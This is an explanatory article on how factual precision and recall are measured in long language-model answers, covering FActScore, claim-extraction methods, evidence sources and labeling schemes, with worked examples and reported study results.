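# Factual precision and factual recall in long language model answers

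## What does factual precision measure?

Factual precision is the share of the claims in a generated text that a chosen source of evidence supports. A text with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, has a factual precision of 90 percent. Researchers use the measure to grade longer answers from large language models, such as biographies, accounts of historical events or medical advice. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave the measure the form that much later work follows. Researchers usually pair factual precision with factual recall, which concerns the facts that an answer leaves out.

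A grader can mark a short answer, such as the capital of a country, simply right or wrong, but longer answers mix correct and incorrect information. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from an early version of ChatGPT, a sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. Some earlier graders added a label for partial support, which is subjective enough that annotators often disagree about it. Others required every piece of information to be supported. Under that rule, two short biographies that Min and colleagues use as an example both score zero, although two thirds of the claims are supported in one and a tenth in the other.

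A single verdict per answer also depends heavily on how many claims the answer makes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.4, the newer model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, so each answer has more chances to contain an error. Suppose 4 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent. An answer with 20 claims then has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate per claim falls by a quarter, to 3 percent, but the answer grows to 26 claims, the chance is still 55 percent.

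The share of answers that contain any error is still useful, for example to a patient who plans to act on an answer, and developers still publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports it for conversations flagged by users, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports it alongside the percentage of claims with an error. But this measure counts an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that invents someone's whole career, while factual precision distinguishes between them.

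### From answer to score

In this literature, a claim is a short statement from an answer that carries one piece of information and can be checked on its own. Many papers call it an "atomic fact" or "atomic unit". The extractor is the model or person that splits the answer into claims. The evidence source is the material the claims are checked against, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a fixed set of pages. The checker is the model or person that decides whether the source supports each claim. A scoring method consists of these parts and a rule for averaging.

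Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented botanist: "Agnes Tolland (1902–1971) was a Scottish botanist. She studied in Glasgow, described two species of alpine moss and won the Harcourt Medal in 1954. She spent her last years in Norway." The extractor splits the three sentences into eight claims. The checker then compares each claim with an invented encyclopedia article on Tolland.

| Claim | Evidence in the article | Verdict |
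|---|---|---|
| Agnes Tolland was born in 1902. | Birth year 1902 | Supported |
| Agnes Tolland died in 1971. | Death year 1971 | Supported |
| Agnes Tolland was Scottish. | Born and raised in Perth, Scotland | Supported |
| Agnes Tolland was a botanist. | A career in botany | Supported |
| Agnes Tolland studied in Glasgow. | A single degree, from Edinburgh | Not supported |
| Agnes Tolland described two species of alpine moss. | The names of both species | Supported |
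| Agnes Tolland won the Harcourt Medal in 1954. | The medal, dated 1945 | Not supported |
| Agnes Tolland spent her last years in Norway. | Nothing about her last years | Not supported |

Five of the eight claims have support, so the answer's factual precision is 62.5 percent. A strict grader working sentence by sentence would pass only the first sentence, for a score of 33 percent.

The article contradicts the claim about Glasgow and doesn't mention the move to Norway. The calculation counts both claims as unsupported, although Tolland may well have moved to Norway. A claim is supported if the chosen source backs it, whether or not it is true. The result also depends on how the extractor divides the text into claims. If it had split the medal claim into the award, which the article confirms, and the year, which it doesn't, the same biography would have scored six out of nine, or 67 percent.

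*FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a method for correcting long answers, still uses the same fraction. It counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source indisputably backs it.

### The FActScore definition

Min and colleagues define their score in two steps. Let *y* be one answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* the list of claims in it and *C* the evidence source. The precision of that answer is

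$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, so the formula is just supported claims divided by all claims. For a model *M* and a set of prompts *X*, the score of the model is the average of these values over the prompts that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

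The condition at the end excludes every prompt that the model abstained from answering. Refusals therefore don't lower the score, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside it.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because they meet these conditions fairly well. Biographies contain specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people widely and is mostly self-consistent.

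Their data include claims that are hard to label as supported or unsupported. When two annotators labelled the same answers, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on which model wrote the answers. About 70 percent of the disagreements came from debatable claims, and most of the rest from annotation mistakes. One debatable claim called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer. He was not known as one, but he had produced a music video. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. The main text of its page on Tim Fischer, a former Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gives 2009 as the start of his posting, while a table on the same page gives 2008. Whether a claim about the start year counts as supported depends on which passage the checker reads.

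Weighting every claim equally is a different kind of simplification, because no source could confirm or refute that the claims matter equally. In one annotated sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia, the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show earned as much credit as the claim that she had appeared in it. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) goes further, arguing that a flat list of independent yes-or-no checks cannot express how the facts in a good answer are ordered and grouped. That seems right for an explanation or a chronology, where much of the content is in how the facts connect, but it matters less for a short biography, which is close to a list of facts.

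### Per-answer and pooled averages

FActScore computes the percentage of supported claims in each answer and then averages the percentages. An alternative is to pool the claims from all the answers and compute one percentage. Suppose a model gives two answers, one with 9 of 10 claims supported and the other with 30 of 50. Averaging the two percentages gives (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 percent. Pooling the claims gives 39 / 60 = 65 percent, which is ten points lower.

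The per-answer average gives short and long answers equal weight, so it describes a typical answer. Pooling gives longer responses more weight, as *DisasterVLG* (2026) notes, and describes a typical claim. The two agree when precision is unrelated to length, but pooling produces the lower figure when longer answers are less accurate. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports such a gap in a related kind of test, which grades answers on lists of assertions. Averaging per question put all three tested models roughly 3 points above their pooled scores.

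Developers have not settled on one rule. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announcement defines its error rate as a "macro-average" over responses, which is the per-answer method. OpenAI's August 2026 update refers to the percentage of claims "across responses", which suggests pooling. The two companies' figures may therefore measure different quantities.

An averaging rule must also handle answers that contain no claims, for which precision is zero divided by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small open model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored the results on common tests. After training with one of these methods, FAITH, the model gave answers of about one word, and most of its answers to a set of general fact-seeking instructions yielded no claims. Its precision on that set was 0.101 when empty answers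 counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. The ratio of the two figures implies that the higher one covers only about 13 percent of the answers.

A score labelled "FActScore" may not follow the published formula exactly. According to the *FActScore* page on PyPI, the public Python package index, the official software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims unless the user turns the penalty off. It also returns the unpenalised score, the share of prompts answered and the average number of claims.

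### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues had people do this work by hand before automating any of it. They drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. The sample was spread evenly over 20 categories that combined region with how well known the person was. They then asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine.

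After the researchers filtered out refusals, freelance annotators corrected the list of claims that InstructGPT had extracted from each biography. A separate group with fact-checking experience compared the claims with English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. The work cost about $4 per biography.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore |
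|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI's result surprised the researchers, since a system with a search engine could in principle have copied the right Wikipedia page and scored 100 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from irrelevant claims, which count against the system because they stay in the denominator. Some elaborate on an earlier falsehood, such as a detail about a TV show in which the subject never appeared. Others concern a different person, and PerplexityAI produced many of these by copying search results that had little to do with the request. In the study's breakdown, 14.8 percent of its claims were irrelevant and 11.1 percent were relevant but unsupported. Counting only the relevant claims would give it a score of roughly 85 percent. Its citations did not indicate accuracy,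 since 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported sentences carried one.

These scores are now out of date. xAI later tested Grok 4.1, with web search, on 500 biography prompts from the same project, and VentureBeat reports an error rate of 2.97 percent, down from 9.89 percent for an earlier version. OpenAI published a chart showing a rate of about 1 percent on FActScore prompts for gpt-5-thinking with browsing. These rates measure the share of claims judged wrong, and they come from different checkers and a larger prompt set, so subtracting them from 100 does not give figures strictly comparable with the 71.5 percent of 2023. Still, the improvement is far too large for differences in method to explain all of it.

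### Accurate but incomplete

Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it actually contains. Most research on long answers has focused on precision, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics* calls the work on recall a "thinner thread."

Min and colleagues show the difference between factual precision and recall with a ChatGPT-style biography of Mary I of England. The passage gives July 1553 as the start of her reign over England and Ireland and names her parents, Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. It also covers the annulment of their marriage, Mary's removal from the line of succession, the accession of her half-brother Edward VI in 1547 and her humiliation at being declared illegitimate. Its factual precision is high, but it omits how Mary regained her place in the succession and became queen.

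## What counts as one claim?

The extractor determines the number of claims in an answer, which is the denominator of factual precision. The same answer can therefore get different scores with two different extractors, even if the evidence source and the checker are the same.

Min and colleagues annotated a sentence that said Ylona Garcia had appeared in three TV shows. Wikipedia supported her appearance in the first, *ASAP*, but not in the other two. The annotators worked with eight claims from it, but an extractor could also have produced three, or treated the whole sentence as one claim.

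| Split | Content of the claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | She appeared in all three shows | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Three claims | One appearance each | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Eight claims | The three appearances, a general claim that she appeared on TV, what *ASAP* stands for, and that each of the three is a TV show | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The annotators marked two of the eight claims as irrelevant because they only identify the unsupported shows as TV shows. A checker that tests only for support would probably count both as supported, which would raise the score to 75 percent.

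Fine splitting helps here because the sentence is partly right. It can also lower a score when the errors are concentrated in one sentence. Suppose an answer has four short correct sentences and one long sentence that is wrong throughout. If each sentence counts as one claim, the answer's precision is 80 percent. If the extractor splits the long sentence into six unsupported claims and still counts each short sentence as one, precision falls to 40 percent.

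Extractors differ widely in how many claims they produce. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for each. DnD produced 27,717 claims, SAFE 22,786, Claimify (the researchers' own method) 12,406, and VeriScore 7,420.

According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), a higher score is not evidence of better splitting. For one of the splitting methods it compared, the original text supported only 86 percent of the extracted claims, so a checker would have graded some statements that the answer never made. The paper recommends discarding such claims before checking. Discarding them still does not guarantee that the remaining claims are true exactly when the original text is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal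 methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting preserves truth.

### How finely to split

FActScore splits answers into the smallest claims. Its extractor takes one sentence at a time and lists every separate piece of information in it. The people who corrected these lists for Min and colleagues split the extracted claims further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent, so the right size for a claim was a matter of judgement even in short biographies.

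Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, which can be split into one claim per state. But an extractor could also produce the claims that at least one state has such a ban and that California exists. They do not judge an extractor by how finely it splits claims, partly because earlier work found that finer claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

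Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, split answers less finely. They define a claim as a description of a single event or state, together with the modifiers that identify it, such as a time or place. For example, "Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993" is one claim. They chose this definition partly because splitting too finely produces overlapping claims. SAFE, an earlier method that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, turned a single description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so the answer gets credit four times for one statement.

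Larger claims make scoring harsher. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. If a single claim gives the year, founder and place of Nvidia's founding, and only the year is wrong, the answer gets no credit for the founder or the place.

### How much context to restore

A claim taken out of its sentence may no longer make sense. FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns as they are, and Song and colleagues cite a claim about "his notable film credits" extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The checker can guess who "his" refers to in a biography, but not in an answer about several people.

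SAFE splits an answer into claims, then rewrites vague references in a separate step. VeriScore shows the extractor up to three sentences before and one after the sentence in question, so that it can fill in names as it extracts claims. Claimify also reads the surrounding text, and it puts any context it has inferred in brackets to distinguish it from the original wording. If a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't settle which is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence. With GPT-4o as the extractor, it dropped 3.2 percent of sentences for this reason.

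A claim can still lack necessary context after its pronouns are replaced. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is grammatical and names its subject. But a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and reject the claim, even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. They have a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts.

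With Google as the search engine, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5 to 13.0 percent of claims, depending on the extractor, with Claimify lowest. For all four extractors, more claims lost support than gained it, so missing context tends to raise precision slightly, by about 1 to 3 points in this test.

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people check extracted claims for such faults. They sampled answers to 14 real user prompts from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B and ran SAFE's extractor on them. Four annotators examined each of the 451 resulting claims and found 12.68 percent of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51 percent had lost a condition, 38 percent referred to something ambiguous, and 6 percent made a comparison without saying with what. In one answer about gold, the extractor produced the claim that the price could fall by 20 to 50 percent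 or more, but left out the original sentence's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared.

The annotators also found content that was missing from the claims. An answer yielded 24.5 claims on average, and these left out an average of 1.24 statements about how events relate to each other, such as what caused what or what came first.

VeriFact, the method developed in this study, adds a repair stage to SAFE. Three language models check for incomplete claims and missing relations. If at least one model flags a problem, VeriFact rewrites the incomplete claim or adds a new claim for the missing relation. This stage catches 89 percent of the incomplete claims and 85 percent of the missing relations that people find, but it also raises many false alarms and requires several extra model calls.

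To test whether incomplete claims affect a checker's labels, Liu and colleagues took a second set of claims in which annotators had corrected the incomplete ones by hand, and ran the same checker on the versions before and after correction. The label changed for 24.9 percent of the corrected claims, with far fewer labelled as supported and many more as contradicted. If the same rate held in the first study, where 12.68 percent of claims were incomplete, correcting them would change the label of about 3 percent of all claims.

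Another comparison of extractors in the paper found much higher rates of incomplete claims, at 70.4 percent for FActScore, 56.7 percent for SAFE and 22.5 percent for VeriFact. These rates don't apply to ordinary answers because the researchers, to save annotation time, picked answers in which SAFE's extractor had produced many incomplete claims. That is why SAFE's rate is more than four times its rate in the first study. GPT-4o rather than people judged completeness in this comparison, and single models agreed only modestly with the annotators. The figures are still useful for ranking the extractors, although choosing answers by SAFE's failures may put SAFE at a disadvantage.

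### Which sentences to skip

Long answers contain advice, opinions, jokes and hypothetical examples as well as facts. FActScore treats everything as a claim, which causes few problems in biographies. SAFE's extractor does the same on other kinds of text, where it has produced claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number."

VeriScore's extractor leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. When Song and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's responses, it extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies, 1.71 from explanations for laypeople and 0.03 from creative stories. Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93 percent of their judgements. However, they were asked to choose the list with the most checkable and the least uncheckable content, which favoured VeriScore, and were not asked whether the list covered the text.

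VeriScore's weakness is coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label 6,490 sentences from Copilot's answers, and 63 percent contained a factual claim. The researchers then checked which sentences each extractor had used.

| Extractor | Factual sentences it used | Other sentences it skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
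| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% |

VeriScore skipped almost a third of the factual sentences, so its precision describes only the rest of the answer. SAFE and DnD extracted something from nearly every sentence. Claimify struck the best balance between these extremes, although its developers designed the comparison and one of them was among the annotators. Its advantage comes mainly from a first stage that rewrites sentences mixing fact and opinion to keep only the checkable part. Without that stage, its score for covering the right content fell from 83.7 to 54.4 percent.

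A sentence can also be factual but irrelevant. SAFE removes irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that this step also discards claims worth checking. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every training method whose models still gave long answers.

The four main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Size of a claim | Context | Selection |
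|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One piece of information | Leaves pronouns unresolved | Extracts everything |
| VeriScore | One event or state with its modifiers | Fills in names from nearby sentences | Skips opinion, advice and fiction |
| Claimify | A simple statement, with no fixed limit on fineness | Marks inferred context and drops ambiguous sentences | Keeps only the checkable part of each sentence |
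| VeriFact | As in SAFE, plus claims about cause and time | Rewrites incomplete claims | Adds no filter of its own |

### True in parts, false as a whole

An answer can be false even though every claim in it has support. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Meta's open model Llama-13b-chat wrote a single biography that combined the swimmer's birth with the other man's death. Each claim matches one of the pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100 percent, even though no such man existed.

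Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave models five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography. They also devised a modified score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and matches each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best. A claim counts as supported only if that page supports it. Annotators scored 100 biographies per model with both the original score and D-FActScore.

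| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

We can't infer much about current systems from the size of the gaps, because these models are from 2023 and the task makes mix-ups likely. But the change also reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama had the higher FActScore because it was better at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu ranked higher after the change because it was better at not confusing the people with each other.

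Splitting can lose other connections too. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, though they don't test such cases. Both halves are true, and only the "because" is wrong. If the extractor outputs just the two halves, the error is lost before checking begins.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with the order of events. In one of their examples, a man is violent towards his partner, they break up, and she later goes out with someone else. The same events in a different order suggest that her outing provoked the violence. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes, had a model break them into events, shuffled the events and had the model write a fluent summary in the false order. They measured how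 well 17 automatic evaluators could tell the original summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

FActScore scored 50.45 with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The same model scored 64.23, the best result, when it compared the whole summary with the source. Stronger models would probably do better at comparing whole summaries, but they would not help FActScore much, because the extractor has already removed the order of events.

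The researchers' own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks both the individual claims and the order of the events. It did over 8 percent better than the existing methods that check text piece by piece. But an error in the order belongs to a sequence of events, so it can't be traced to a single false claim.

### Proposals from 2026

Newer methods try to keep more context while still using small units. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to identify relations such as cause, time order and attribution before it splits a sentence, so that the claims preserve them. The model produced an average of 8.14 claims per text, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's prompt. When a checker used these claims to sort texts into supported and unsupported, its macro-F1, the average of the F1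 scores for the two groups, was 71.75 percent. That was 1.99 points higher than with VeriScore's prompt and 6.24 higher than with FActScore's. A failed claim still shows roughly where the error is, but it contains more details that could be wrong. The training also rewarded claims that led one particular checker to the right verdict, so the gain may be smaller with a different checker.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but scores it separately. For the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, TriQua stores the population figure as the core and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker sees all the components together and marks any that are wrong. The core and the two qualifiers each count as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, the claim loses one unit out of three, whereas VeriScore would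 fail the whole claim.

The researchers compared the scores with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore project. With their main model, TriQua's scores were off by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses simple subject–relation–object claims, and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tried. The improvement is small, and the human scores are based on small claims counted one by one, which favours a method with partial credit. When TriQua had to pass or fail each claim as a whole, its error rose to 9.2 points.

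TriQua locates errors most precisely of these methods, but checking every component can make it too strict. On a separate set of short claims supplied with evidence, the main model scored 85.9 percent with TriQua and 86.2 percent when it checked the claims directly, without splitting them. A smaller model scored 83.5 percent with TriQua and 87.6 percent with direct checking. However, direct checking doesn't identify which part of a claim failed, and the test didn't include searching for evidence, where smaller claims might help.

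*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when the sentence seems to need it. The method first draws a graph of how the people, places and things in the sentence are linked. If the graph is compact and connected, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks the links one at a time and runs new searches for those it can't settle. With GPT-4o-mini, it checked about 63 percent of sentences whole. It checked 17.5 units per answer, about half of VeriScore's 33.6.

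On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck sorted them into supported, refuted and undecided with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 57.1 percent, and VeriScore with 51.8 percent. When refuted and undecided were merged into one group, the two methods were about equal, at 73.8 and 74.4 percent. Factual precision uses only the distinction between supported and not supported, so ElementCheck's gain on the three groups would barely affect a precision score.

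ElementCheck also gives its final verdict on the whole sentence. If a sentence on the direct route fails, the reader doesn't learn whether the name, the date or the place was wrong, which splitting into claims was meant to show. The method also only partly handles errors that span several paragraphs, including many false causal links.

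## What does it mean for a claim to be supported?

A claim can be true but unsupported, or supported but false, because support depends on the chosen source. The table shows four cases, with examples Min and colleagues found when checking claims against Wikipedia.

| Case | Claim | Evidence | How precision counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. | His article dates this to November 2020 | Supported |
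| True but absent from the source | Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. | The newspaper's article lists him, but his own doesn't mention it | Unsupported, if the source is only his own article |
| False and contradicted | Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. | November 2020 | Unsupported |
| False but repeated by the source | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for debut directors. | The article's text mentions several awards, but a table lists only one | Supported, if the checker relies on the text |

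Precision counts Arbore's real job the same as Teixeira's wrong date, even though this looks unfair, because there is rarely a page that contradicts invented details about obscure people. If precision ignored claims that the source doesn't cover, a model could invent such details without lowering its score.

### Why 30 claims failed in 2023

Min and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, and sorted them by reason.

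| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a name, date or other word | 10 | Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year (he was Pitcher of the Week) |
| One sentence contradicts the claim less directly | 3 | The film *Zero* was successful (it was a commercial failure) |
| The page lacks something it would probably include if it were true | 7 | The actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities |
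| The claim is subjective | 5 | Chadwick Boseman's achievements will prove heroic |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about Arbore |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | Nadiadwala's awards for *Kick* |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | Arbore's job at *Românul* |

Only 13 of the 30 claims conflict with a particular sentence. Another seven failed because Wikipedia doesn't mention them, which is stronger evidence against some claims than others. An actor's page would probably list a major film role, but it could easily leave out donations to charity.

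The subjective claims failed for a different reason. PerplexityAI copied the praise for Boseman from a *Guardian* journalist quoted in Boseman's Wikipedia article and presented it as fact. The article only supports the claim that the journalist wrote those words.

The annotators' mistakes typically involved information missing from the subject's own page. Unsupported claims made up only 11.1 percent of PerplexityAI's total, so if annotators had mislabeled one in ten of them, correcting those labels would raise its score by about one point.

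### Which source to check against

Researchers mainly use four kinds of evidence, and each has different weaknesses.

| Evidence source | Coverage | Reliability | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Good for well-known people and events | Mostly consistent, with some errors | High with a dated copy, lower with live pages |
| Web search snippets | Widest | Mixed, and short excerpts can lack context | Low, because search results change |
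| Full stored pages | Limited to the collection | Depends on the pages, but offers more context than snippets | High for the evidence itself |
| A small retrieved set | Limited to what the search found | Depends on the search and the pages | High if the researchers save the set |

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) uses web search as well as Wikipedia because the web covers recent, local and specialised facts that Wikipedia lacks. The difference in coverage can be large. In *FACTREASONER*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model answer 200 questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians, then checked the claims in its answers separately against Wikipedia and Google results. With DeepSeek-V3 as the checker, precision was 43 percent with Wikipedia and 69 percent with Google. With Llama 3.1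 70B and FActScore's checking instructions, it was 69 percent with Wikipedia and 82 percent with Google. Part of the gap may come from the amount of evidence, since they retrieved three results per claim from Wikipedia but five from Google.

A fact can also be on Wikipedia but hard to find. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined support for the claims in 1,500 articles about people. The evidence for a claim often consisted of several statements that a reader had to combine, and standard search methods had trouble retrieving it.

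Some researchers accept narrower coverage to get stable results. LongFact contains 2,280 questions on 38 topics, and its creators proposed checking answers with Google. *IUQ* (2026) instead selects 50 LongFact questions that have their own Wikipedia entries, to keep its results consistent and reproducible. Its scores therefore describe only topics that Wikipedia covers well.

Storing a large collection of pages keeps the evidence fixed, but the checker still has to find the right passage. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), using 293 claims from fact-checking datasets and one small open model. In one condition, the model searched small stores built from evidence that human annotators had selected. In the other, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the wider web, a full collection of archived pages. Its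 verdicts were 17 to 29 percentage points less accurate with the larger collections. For the web claims, the evidence also changed from annotators' written answers to page text, so their drop in accuracy doesn't measure search difficulty alone.

A small set of evidence worked well in this test because people had chosen it. A small set from an automatic search may omit the necessary page. Scores can also vary even with fixed evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated identical requests, the model sometimes gave a different verdict.

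Sources can also disagree. VeriScore treats a claim as inconclusive if one search result supports part of it and another contradicts the same part. FactReasoner, the method of Marinescu and colleagues, instead uses the conflicting passages to calculate the probability that the claim is true. It initially gives each retrieved passage a 99 percent chance of being true, which users can lower for less reliable sources. In one example, a passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. The claim then has a 32 percent chance of being true and counts as unsupported. If a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59 percent and the claim counts as supported. In tests on biographies, however, comparing passages with each other barely changed the results, because most of the related passages agreed.

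### Two labels or three

The simplest scheme has two labels. The checker in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses only Wikipedia and marks a claim unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or the search finds no support. Song and colleagues define three labels for VeriScore: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. But in their human study, the search results directly contradicted very few claims, so they merged the last two labels into "unsupported."

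*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) separates unsupported claims from contradicted ones. Across six models and three sets of questions, most of the claims that failed were unsupported rather than contradicted. Contradictions were most common in biographies, where an answer can get a fact such as a birth year plainly wrong.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, label claims as supported, unsupported or undecidable. They use "unsupported" for claims that the evidence shows to be wrong, so the word covers fewer claims than it does in VeriScore. Their hallucination score penalises undecidable claims too, but at a lower rate:

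$$H = \frac{U + \alpha D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Here *U* is the number of unsupported claims, *D* is the number of undecidable claims, and *V* is the number of all checkable claims in the answer. The weight α is 0.5, and a lower score is better.

Suppose an answer has ten claims, of which the evidence supports six, contradicts one and leaves three undecided.

| Scheme | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
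| Two labels | 6 / 10 | 60% precision |
| Three labels | 6 / 10, 1 / 10 and 3 / 10 | 60% precision, 10% contradicted, 30% undecided |
| FactBench's hallucination score | (1 + 0.5 × 3) / √10 | 0.79 |

Precision is the same with two or three labels, but the third label separates claims that the evidence contradicts from other unsupported claims. If the evidence contradicted all four unsupported claims, precision would still be 60 percent, but the hallucination score would rise to 1.26. A developer who counted only contradicted claims as errors could report a claim error rate of 10 percent for the original answer, even though its precision is 60 percent.

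The hallucination score is higher, meaning worse, for a longer answer than for a shorter one with the same error rate. It is therefore not a percentage. An answer with 40 claims and the same proportions of each label would score 1.58, twice the score of the answer with ten. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose the square root so that a long answer's many claims would not hide its errors.

The weight of 0.5 is based on a manual check of 570 undecidable claims, 57 percent of which were factual. The share varied by model, from 51 percent for Llama 3.1 405B to 68 percent for GPT-4o. Using the same weight for every model therefore underestimates the accuracy of GPT-4o's undecidable claims.

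Precision gives no credit for undecidable claims, which can lower a model's score because of its style. On FactBench's hardest questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6 percent and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.1 percent. The larger model had a lower share of unsupported claims but more undecidable ones, largely because it used more subjective adjectives. For example, it described a guidebook to the Debian operating system as "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics, which the checker marked as undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guidebook to the basics, and the checker marked that claim as supported.

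The choice of labels can also affect which claims the checker accepts. Marinescu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the same biography claims and the same Wikipedia evidence with different checking instructions. Precision was 59 percent with FActScore's two-label instructions, 47 percent with FactBench's three-label instructions and 38 percent with VeriScore's. Human annotators had put precision at 62 percent. The three-label instructions were also stricter about what counts as support, so the number of labels may not be the cause. Merging the labels afterwards does not undo the effect, whatever its cause.

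A system can label a claim undecided even when it has the evidence to decide. In the easy condition of the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the system wrongly marked 34 claims as lacking evidence, though it had retrieved all the evidence it needed for 33 of them.

### One model, scores from 8 to 35 percent

These choices can change a model's score considerably. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, before any further training. Jafari and colleagues report 8.0 percent for the same model. Both papers used biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore human study.

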